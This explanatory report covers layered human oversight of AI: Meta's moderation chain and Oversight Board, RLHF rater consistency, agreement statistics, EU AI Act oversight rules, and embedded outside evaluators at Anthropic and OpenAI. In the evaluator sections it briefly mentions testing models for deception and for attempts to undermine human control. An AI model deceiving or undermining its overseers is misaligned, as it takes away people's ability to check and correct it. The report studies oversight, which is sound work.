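# Layered Human Oversight of AI and the Consistency of Evaluators' Values

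## What does it mean for people to check the people who check AI?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system and can usually change what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to include intervening while a system runs, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting settings to improve later results. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Overseers also make mistakes, so organisations often appoint other people to check them, which creates layers of oversight.

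Content moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, works this way. Software scans posts and removes many that appear to break the company's rules. It sends a smaller number to human moderators, who decide whether each post stays up. A user who thinks a decision is wrong can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, an independent body that selects some of these cases for review. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes all the Board's case decisions as binding on Meta.

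One of those cases began in September 2020, when a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police and depicted police violence. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), Meta wrongly added the image to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of pictures whose copies software can remove automatically. The software then removed the cartoon across the platform. The Board reports that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Those appeals restored individual posts, but the image stayed in the bank, where it had caused the removals, until the case reached the Board. The Board concluded that such banks can amplify a single human reviewer's mistake.

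An *overseer* is anyone with a duty to check an AI system or the people who check it. An *evaluator* is an overseer who judges the system's outputs or actions, whether to train it, test it or approve what it does. An *oversight chain* is a sequence of overseers in which each layer checks the work of the layer below. A moderator who upholds or rejects a software flag is an evaluator, and a Board member who reviews the moderator's decision is an overseer one or more layers up. Chains also exist outside social media. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which an operator watches single outputs, a domain expert takes the borderline cases and a compliance officer monitors how the operators communicate with the developers.

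### First-degree and second-degree oversight

The layers of oversight act at different times. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) sorts overseers by counterfactual influence, meaning whether their involvement could have changed the initial output. People who could have changed it exercise *first-degree oversight*, such as a doctor who weighs a diagnostic prediction before choosing a treatment, or a judge who reads an algorithm's risk score before ruling on a defendant. *Second-degree oversight* happens after a decision has been made. Auditors, appeal bodies and people who read system logs can correct or reverse the decision, but they had no part in making it.

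Laux suggests that the distinction may affect who is liable when a decision causes damage. It also matters to the person affected, because a first-degree overseer can prevent a wrongful removal, while a second-degree overseer can only end one that has already lasted some time. And a corrective layer covers only the decisions that somebody contests or selects for audit.

Full automation makes the test harder to apply. Someone at a card company decides how probable fraud must be before the system rejects a payment, and from then on the system acts alone. That person has influenced every later rejection without looking at any of them. Laux accepts that developers often have such counterfactual influence, and would decide case by case whether to give them oversight duties. Similarly, whoever added the Colombian cartoon to the image bank decided in advance what would happen to copies that nobody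 at Meta had yet seen.

Laux also remarks that second-degree oversight can have layers of its own. He gives the example of Meta, where moderators exercise first-degree oversight and the Oversight Board oversees them. Counting the company's internal appeals, there are two corrective layers above the moderators, and the Board is the upper one. Although the Board provides second-degree oversight of existing posts, it can also shape initial decisions on future ones. In the cartoon case, for example, it told Meta to remove harmless images from its banks faster. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 Board recommendations by the end of 2025.

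Overseers of either degree may still do the job badly. Laux expects some to lack competence and others to have bad incentives, and he proposes six design principles to address these problems.

Meta has begun to move its people from moderating content to overseeing the AI that moderates it. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors, while people would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wants them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. When a model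 takes over a moderator's decisions, the people who remain either shape the model beforehand or correct it afterwards.

Sometimes a moderation mistake goes uncorrected for a while. In September 2026 the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* dealt with a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor. Two people, one of them the councillor, reported the video and appealed when it stayed up. Human moderators and Meta's internal appeals are both supposed to check the software's decisions before a case reaches the Board, but no person at either layer reviewed the video before the Board raised the matter. One case cannot show how common that is. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams have half their former staff and that users find it harder than before to get a bad decision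 fixed. Meta rejects the charge and reports that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) repeats a call for independent oversight during the transition, and the Board has had early, confidential access to the new system.

### People who rate outputs for training

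Much of the evidence about evaluators comes from people who rate language models' answers, most often for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, evaluators see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when a is higher by 1. Finally, the developers train the original model to produce answers that score highly, using the reward model in place of the evaluators to judge far more answers than people could read.

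By Laux's test, these evaluators resemble the person who sets the fraud threshold, since they influence a great many later outputs and see none of them. If evaluators choose A over B 60% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.4, whether every evaluator wavers between the two answers or 60% of them firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. A second layer of reviewers would need to respond differently to these two cases. Clearer instructions might steady evaluators who waver, but if evaluators firmly disagree, somebody has to decide whose view counts.

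Moderation and model training also overlap. According to heise online, Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals, so judgements that once corrected the software case by case now help shape how it moderates.

### Consistency, agreement and correctness

Meta's figure of 13% fewer mistakes depends on what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that before deployment the company compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If the figure also treats those reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, then a "mistake" is a disagreement with them, and they could be wrong.

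Three properties of evaluators' judgements are easily confused. *Self-consistency* is how often one evaluator gives the same judgement when shown the same or an equivalent case again. *Agreement between evaluators* is how often different evaluators give the same judgement on the same case. *Correctness* is how closely a judgement matches the right answer, if there is one.

Suppose the rules forbid posts 1 and 2 and allow posts 3 and 4. Two moderators judge all four posts on Monday and again on Friday, after forgetting their first answers. One removes posts 1 and 3 on both days, and the other removes posts 2 and 4 on both days. Each moderator is self-consistent, but they disagree with each other on every post, and each judges two of the four correctly, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average.

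Now suppose that both remove only posts 1 and 3 on Monday and only posts 2 and 4 on Friday, perhaps because a team leader gave them opposite advice in between. They agree perfectly on each day, but both have reversed every verdict and are still right only half the time.

An example of correctness without agreement or consistency is harder to construct and needs more than one judgement. Suppose two moderators score how harmful a post is from 0 to 10, and the right score is 6. On Monday they give 4 and 8, and on Friday they give 8 and 4. Their average is right on both days, though neither moderator agrees with the other or with their own earlier score.

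If every case has one right answer, an evaluator who is always right must repeat every verdict and agree with anyone else who is always right, so inconsistency is evidence of error. A moderator who reverses 20% of verdicts on a second look was wrong at least once on each of those posts, so the error rate averaged over the two rounds is at least 10%. Likewise, if two moderators disagree on 20% of posts, their average error rate is at least 10%. This calculation gives only a minimum, because a moderator who never reverses a verdict may be wrong every time.

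Evaluators can agree with one another and still be wrong because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers still disagree about how strong this tendency is. Moderators who accept every flag from the software will always agree with one another and make the same decision when they review an item again, but they will also share all of the software's errors.

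The floor depends on there being a right answer, and in moderation people often dispute whether there is one. In the case of the fabricated councillor, the Oversight Board split. The majority read the video as accusing refugees as a group of sexual crimes and ordered Meta to remove it as hate speech. A minority thought it targeted the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Other minorities differed over whether the misinformation rules called for a milder label or for removal. All of them had the same video and the same rules. One side may have misread them, or the two sides may weigh speech and harm differently, in which case their disagreement is poor evidence of an error. The Board's ruling binds Meta and so decides what happens to the video, but it isn't necessarily correct.

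### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases on which two evaluators give the same verdict. It works poorly when one verdict is rare. If a careful moderator removes 10 posts out of 100, a colleague who keeps all 100 without reading them will still agree with the moderator on 90.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that two evaluators reached with the agreement they would reach by luck if each kept to their usual share of verdicts but handed them out at random:

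κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The colleague who keeps everything scores exactly 0. The invented figures below are for two moderators reviewing two batches of 100 posts.

| | Batch with many violations | Batch with few violations |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 45 | 5 |
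| Only the first moderator removes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second moderator removes | 5 | 5 |
| Both keep | 45 | 85 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second batch, each moderator removed 10 posts and kept 90. By chance, they would both remove 1% of the posts (0.1 × 0.1) and both keep 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82%. They actually agreed on 90%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Of the 15 posts that at least one moderator wanted to remove, they agreed on only 5, compared with 45 out of 55 in the first batch.

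The same arithmetic means that kappa tends to fall as one verdict becomes rarer, even if the evaluators are no less careful, so kappas from different tasks are hard to compare. Kappa works equally well for measuring how consistent one evaluator's verdicts are across two occasions. It doesn't measure correctness, so a reviewer who copies the first moderator's verdicts will score a perfect 1 even if those verdicts are wrong.

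Any such figure also depends on which cases are counted. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between social media platforms and their users in the EU, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. Users had brought those cases because they thought the platform had got them wrong, so 59% is not an error rate for moderation in general.

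What a chain like Meta's can achieve therefore depends on how its layers are arranged, how consistent its evaluators are with themselves and with one another, and what happens to their inconsistencies as cases move up the layers. The last question has the least evidence because most experiments test a single link, such as one group of raters or one reviewer with a recommendation on the screen. Most conclusions about whole chains are thus inferred from studies of their parts.

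## How are the layers of human oversight arranged in practice?

Four facts describe an oversight chain: who checks whom, what information the upper layer receives, what authority it has over the layer below, and what share of cases it sees. Companies often describe their reviewers without stating this share, although it limits how many errors the reviewers can find. Reviewers who check a random 1% of cases will find, on average, at most 1% of the errors, however careful they are. They can affect the rest only by changing the layer below, for example by rewriting its instructions.

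### Labelling training and test data

In a typical labelling project, contractors rate a model's answers or write better ones. Reviewers, some of them promoted raters, read part of that work and send some of it back. The laboratory's researchers write the instructions and decide which data to use. Ratings and comments go up this chain, while instructions, corrections and decisions about who keeps working come down.

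Raters may also check one another. Bansal (2025), in the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, reports that two of the raters whom the contractor GlobalLogic hires to assess Google's AI sometimes receive the same task, and if their answers differ, they meet to agree on one. One rater told her that in practice the more forceful of the two got their way. Even if neither rater pressures the other, researchers who receive only the agreed answer cannot see that the raters ever differed, so they cannot tell a contested case from an easy one.

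Many projects also plant test items, which look like ordinary tasks but have answers the laboratory has already settled. They let the upper layer check a rater without anyone redoing the work. But one day's items give only a rough measure. Suppose a rater does 200 tasks a day, 10 of them planted, and the laboratory flags anyone who misses two or more. A rater who gets 20% of tasks wrong will go unflagged on 38% of days, while one who gets 10% wrong will be flagged on 26% of days. Over ten days the two would miss about 20 and 10 of 100 planted items, a much easier difference to detect. Because the laboratory has to be sure of the answers, planted items can expose careless raters but reveal little about how raters handle disputed cases.

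Laboratories tend to review test data more thoroughly than training data, because one faulty test item distorts the score of every model tested on it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 programming tasks from a public benchmark. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one serious objection was enough to exclude a task. The final set had 500 tasks.

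In February 2026 OpenAI explained why it had stopped using that set. At least six engineers had re-examined each of 138 tasks, out of the 500, that one of its models could not reliably solve. They found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks the model kept failing, but it means at least 16% of the 500 tasks had a fault that got past three separate raters and a strict rule for combining their verdicts.

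OpenAI arranged the review differently for *GDPval* (2025), a test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Tasks went through an average of five rounds of review by other task writers and additional experts, so late reviewers judged tasks that several people had already read. Reviewers in both projects saw every item. This is practical for a few hundred or a few thousand test tasks, but much less so for the far larger sets of training labels, and laboratories rarely publish what share of those a second person reads.

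### Decisions in use

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk systems, called *providers*, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the system, called *deployers*, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

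The Act also sets up a chain of oversight above these people. A deployer with reason to think a system poses a serious risk must suspend its use and inform both the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which can order the provider to correct or withdraw the system. These rules don't specify what share of outputs a person must review. Article 14 requires only measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an overseer who can stop a system at any moment but reads few of its outputs might still satisfy it.

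A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Human reviewers therefore check every match that leads to action, but they don't see people the software failed to match.

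Since both people must confirm, either can block the action. If each accepted 10% of false matches and rejected 5% of true ones, and their mistakes were independent, the pair would accept 1% of false matches and reject nearly 10% of true ones. The rule thus protects people from wrongful identification, but it also causes more true matches to be missed. The two people's mistakes may well not be independent, because both know that the software has proposed a match. Recital 73, which explains the rule, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and lets automatic log entries serve as a record of the separate checks.

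The two-person rule does not cover systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their own passport. EU or national law can also waive the rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum by treating it as disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check for some of the people who most need it.

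Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

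In review on request, a human reviews a system's decision when the person affected asks. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that people may not know that a system has made a decision about them. Someone who thinks a bank employee refused their loan has no reason to ask for a human review.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a person signs off on. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The EDPS offers no legal interpretation but similarly recommends that, where staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the deployer should presume the system is acting on its own and oversee it accordingly.

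The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but often followed the tool. Their agreement with the tool is weak evidence of automation bias on its own, because officers would also follow scores that they had checked and found reasonable. Distinguishing automation bias from justified agreement would require looking at what officers did when the tool was wrong.

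Overseers also need the authority to act on what they find. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group was a layer of oversight on paper, but EDPS reports that it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

#### The Dagstuhl framework

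Legal duties leave open how an organisation should connect its overseers. Gaube and colleagues propose a structure that came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They treat oversight as something that organisations often have to distribute across individuals, hierarchical layers and separate organisations. At the bottom is the *task layer*, which includes the AI system, any people working with it and the rules they work under. Above it they distinguish at least three kinds of oversight:

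- *Real-time oversight* stops or changes single outputs before they cause harm.
- *Systemic oversight* looks for patterns across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts.

The paper's hospital example shows how the layers connect. A radiologist notices that an AI tool has misread a patient's scan and overrides it. A clinical safety officer studies how often such errors occur and how they affect patients. A governance committee can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions and report the problem to the vendor.

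Each higher layer in this chain has wider authority but works from more condensed information. The radiologist sees one scan in full and can change one report. The committee can change how the hospital treats thousands of patients, but it works mainly from summaries of scans that it never looks at. It may see every case as a number on a dashboard but almost none in detail. A single radiologist may not notice a fault that affects one patient in five hundred, and the committee may miss a single bizarre error because it looks at averages.

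The layers in the framework are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who uses the tool for a diagnosis is also its real-time overseer when they override an output. Three layers may therefore involve fewer than three people, and anyone who holds two adjacent roles is checking their own work.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down roles and decision thresholds showed them that two formally designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They did not observe recruiters doing this. The exercise suggests that the template helps people notice gaps in a design, but it doesn't measure whether the resulting oversight prevents harm.

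The rule for biometric matches puts two people in the same position as those recruiters. A log that records each person's verdict separately at least shows who confirmed what.

### Release and safety decisions at AI companies

An AI company makes far fewer release decisions than a platform has posts to moderate, so its senior people can see every decision, but not all the evidence behind it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how the evidence narrowed as it moved up the company. Staff wrote reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the reports and made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process, and the board could reverse the leadership's decision.

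According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators used to come in late, often receiving only the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing at that stage misses serious risks that arise while a company is still using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself. Its argument about timing holds regardless, since a test of the finished model cannot prevent something that happened months before.

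#### Anthropic and METR

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

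According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, METR's six people have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. Under the reported terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

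Two METR publications from November 2026 show how redaction can affect a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR states that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other AI developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the narrower categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

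In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can therefore see where the two disagree, even if they cannot examine everything behind METR's view.

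METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns an earlier Risk Report, in which Anthropic had already reached its own conclusion. According to the review, the nonprofit also received a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is close to a complete chain of oversight, in which staff write a report, colleagues review it, and outsiders read both. METR receives a lot of information but has much less authority, since none of the reported terms would let it stop a release. It can influence a release by persuading the company or by publishing.

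Access is also a weak indicator of an evaluation's quality. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, who considers the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important too.

#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors, each with its own scope. OpenAI limits the first phase of METR's alignment assessment to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and METR sets its own priorities within that limit (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings.

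Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce accepts no payment for this work.

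| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Conditions on people | Staff may share information as with colleagues | Contact with pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI | OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part |
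| What the company can keep out of the report | Announced terms: narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks each redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

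Under a further condition, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI, the company under review, therefore helps decide which employee testimony becomes public. If it declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Under Transluce's terms, the public will get a report that may be redacted and will not cover internal-only models, although Transluce will have access to at least one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, will get the complete findings. Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. If the arrangement works as described,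 the committee will have a source of information that does not pass through the staff and managers whose work it oversees.

Critics object that this is less than OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values such conversations because employees tell outsiders what those outsiders are missing. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The critics are right about the promise for now, because Transluce itself describes its access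 as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details.

These evaluators see a small, selected part of each company's work, such as one training run or a handful of models. OpenAI's scopes at least show what was selected. A good result for the largest training run is evidence about that run, and extending it to the others requires assuming that the company treats them all alike.

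### Four formats for a second look

Sampling and appeal are ways of choosing which cases get a second look, while independent and informed review differ in whether the second reviewer sees the first verdict. An appeal body or someone checking a random sample can either read the original decision or start afresh. An organisation can therefore combine these methods, though people often list all four as alternatives.

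| Format | What the upper layer gets | What its results measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second review | The case without the first verdict | Agreement between reviewers | Costs a full second judgement, and someone has to settle disagreements |
| Review that sees the first verdict | The case, the verdict and perhaps the reasons | How often reviewers overturn a verdict | Agreement may only be deference |
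| Random sampling | Cases that the organisation draws by chance | An estimate of how often the upper layer would decide differently overall | Most errors stay where they are |
| Appeal | Cases that somebody contests | How often contested verdicts fall | Errors that nobody contests never arrive |

An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Moderators judge 10,000 posts. They remove 1,000, 200 of them wrongly, and keep 9,000, 200 of which they should have removed. For simplicity, the second reviewers in this example are always right.

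If the second reviewers check all 10,000 decisions, they find all 400 mistakes. If they check a random sample of 5%, they do 500 reviews and find about 20 mistakes. The sample also gives a fair estimate of the error rate, roughly 4% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. Suppose instead that they see a decision only when a user appeals a removal, and that 30% of users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, compared with 5% of those whose posts were rightly removed. They then get 100 appeals, of which 60 succeed, so they find three times as many mistakes as with the sample in a fifth as many reviews. But the 60% success rate is far above the 20% of removals that were wrong, and the appeals catch none of the 200 posts that should have been removed but were left up.

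Appeals are therefore more useful for correcting individual decisions, but an organisation needs a random sample to know how well its moderators are doing, and many organisations have reason to want both.

It is harder to decide whether to show the second reviewer the first verdict. A reviewer who works independently gives the organisation a second opinion to compare with the first, but whether two opinions are better than one depends on how often both people miss the same things. A reviewer who sees the verdict and the reasons for it can check a particular step in the argument, which may be the only practical option when the original work took a large team months. METR, for example, could hardly have repeated all the work behind Anthropic's Risk Report. It relied less on the company's verdict by gathering non-public evidence of its own and publishing a separate assessment alongside its review.

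Appeals also work only where someone affected can see the decision. Nobody is notified when a rater mislabels a training example, and an internal model may be unknown outside the company. Errors in these cases are found only if the company looks for them or lets someone else look.

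## Does the same evaluator give the same judgement twice?

When a second reviewer overturns a verdict, the organisation learns that the two reviewers disagreed, but not whether the first would give the same verdict again. To distinguish evaluators who waver from those who firmly disagree, it has to ask the same people twice.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of language data and found that few reported how often annotators agree with themselves. In the paper's own experiments with four language tasks, annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. Other studies, using different measures, have found inconsistency rates ranging from under 1% for clear cases to about 40% for close calls.

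### Why an answer might change

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on many policy questions, many people's answers at one time were almost unrelated to their later answers. He concluded that these people had no opinion on the question and had answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. He called such answers *non-attitudes*.

People often form a preference while they are answering a question, from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change of wording or context can change the answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic described this as a *constructed preference*. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another yet put a higher number on the one they rejected.

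Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply this research to people who rate language models. They argue that developers should find out whether a rating expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other people's ratings. They distinguish four types of response:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone with no real view of the item, and carries no information about their values.
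- A *constructed preference* carries weak information, because a different wording might have produced a different answer.
- A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure of the task, for example when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, though the rater may not have fully settled it.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests, each of which compares two judgements by the same person.

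| Test | What differs between the two judgements | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The occasion | A non-attitude |
| Wording | The phrasing, but not the meaning | A constructed preference |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Settling for an early option, or anchoring on it |
| Related items | The case, but not the value at stake | No coherent position, or an unsettled one |

An evaluator's result on the first three tests is the share of paired judgements that match. The suggested rule for a 100-point scale is to count two scores as a match if they are within about 15 points of each other. For related items, the result is a correlation.

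The tests are better at detecting a change than at explaining it. Someone who constructs an opinion afresh each time may well answer differently next week, so either a constructed preference or a non-attitude could explain a failure on the time test. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the two can look identical from outside. Passing every test also doesn't show that a rating measures what the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive".

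### The same case on another occasion

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). For this dataset, 1,500 people in 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100, but raters could not see the number, so even someone with a firm opinion would have had trouble giving exactly the same score twice.

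In 136 pairs of ratings, the same person scored answers to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. In 71 of these pairs the answers differed, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. The answers were the same in the other 65 pairs, and in 44 of those they also came from the same model. The scores in those 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave both 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether one may bury a geocache, a container hidden for treasure hunters.

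Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't measure how often raters contradict themselves, because the 44 cases include only large contradictions. A pair of scores such as 80 and 82 for the same greeting would have been excluded at the first step. The 44 cases would be 44% of all exact repeats if PRISM contained 100 of them, but 4.4% if it contained 1,000. Likewise, the 57% is a share of large contradictions and doesn't measure how many ordinary ratings are non-attitudes.

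The ICML 2026 version of the paper also gives two incompatible counts of pairs of ratings on similar prompts. Its main table implies about 683 such pairs for PRISM, 19.9% of them at least 15 points apart. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them at least 15 points apart. The appendix also describes the main table's figure for the share of inconsistent PRISM raters as one from earlier drafts. PRISM's design may explain the larger count. Each of its 8,011 conversations opened with one prompt and answers from up to four models, which makes up to six pairs per prompt, or about 48,000 in all. If the appendix counted those pairs, the 54.9% mostly measures how often people thought one model's answer was clearly better than another's, which isn't inconsistency.

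After the opening prompt, PRISM raters saw two answers from the same model at each step. A model may well reply to "thank you" in the same words twice, so some of the 44 contradictions could be different scores that a rater gave to identical answers side by side. That would still be odd, but it wouldn't show that opinions change over time.

#### Ten sessions with the same patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) planned their repeated questions in advance. They showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. In the second of two studies, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight. Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared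 in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers the people who answered at least half the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Stability was measured by how often people gave their own more common answer. In the second study, it was at least 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone chose the same patient, and between 86% and 88% for the three pairs that divided the group. In the first study, it was 90% to 95% for the harder pairs, although only one of them really divided people. The paper's abstract gives instability on controversial pairs as around 10–18%, but its tables show about 10–14%.

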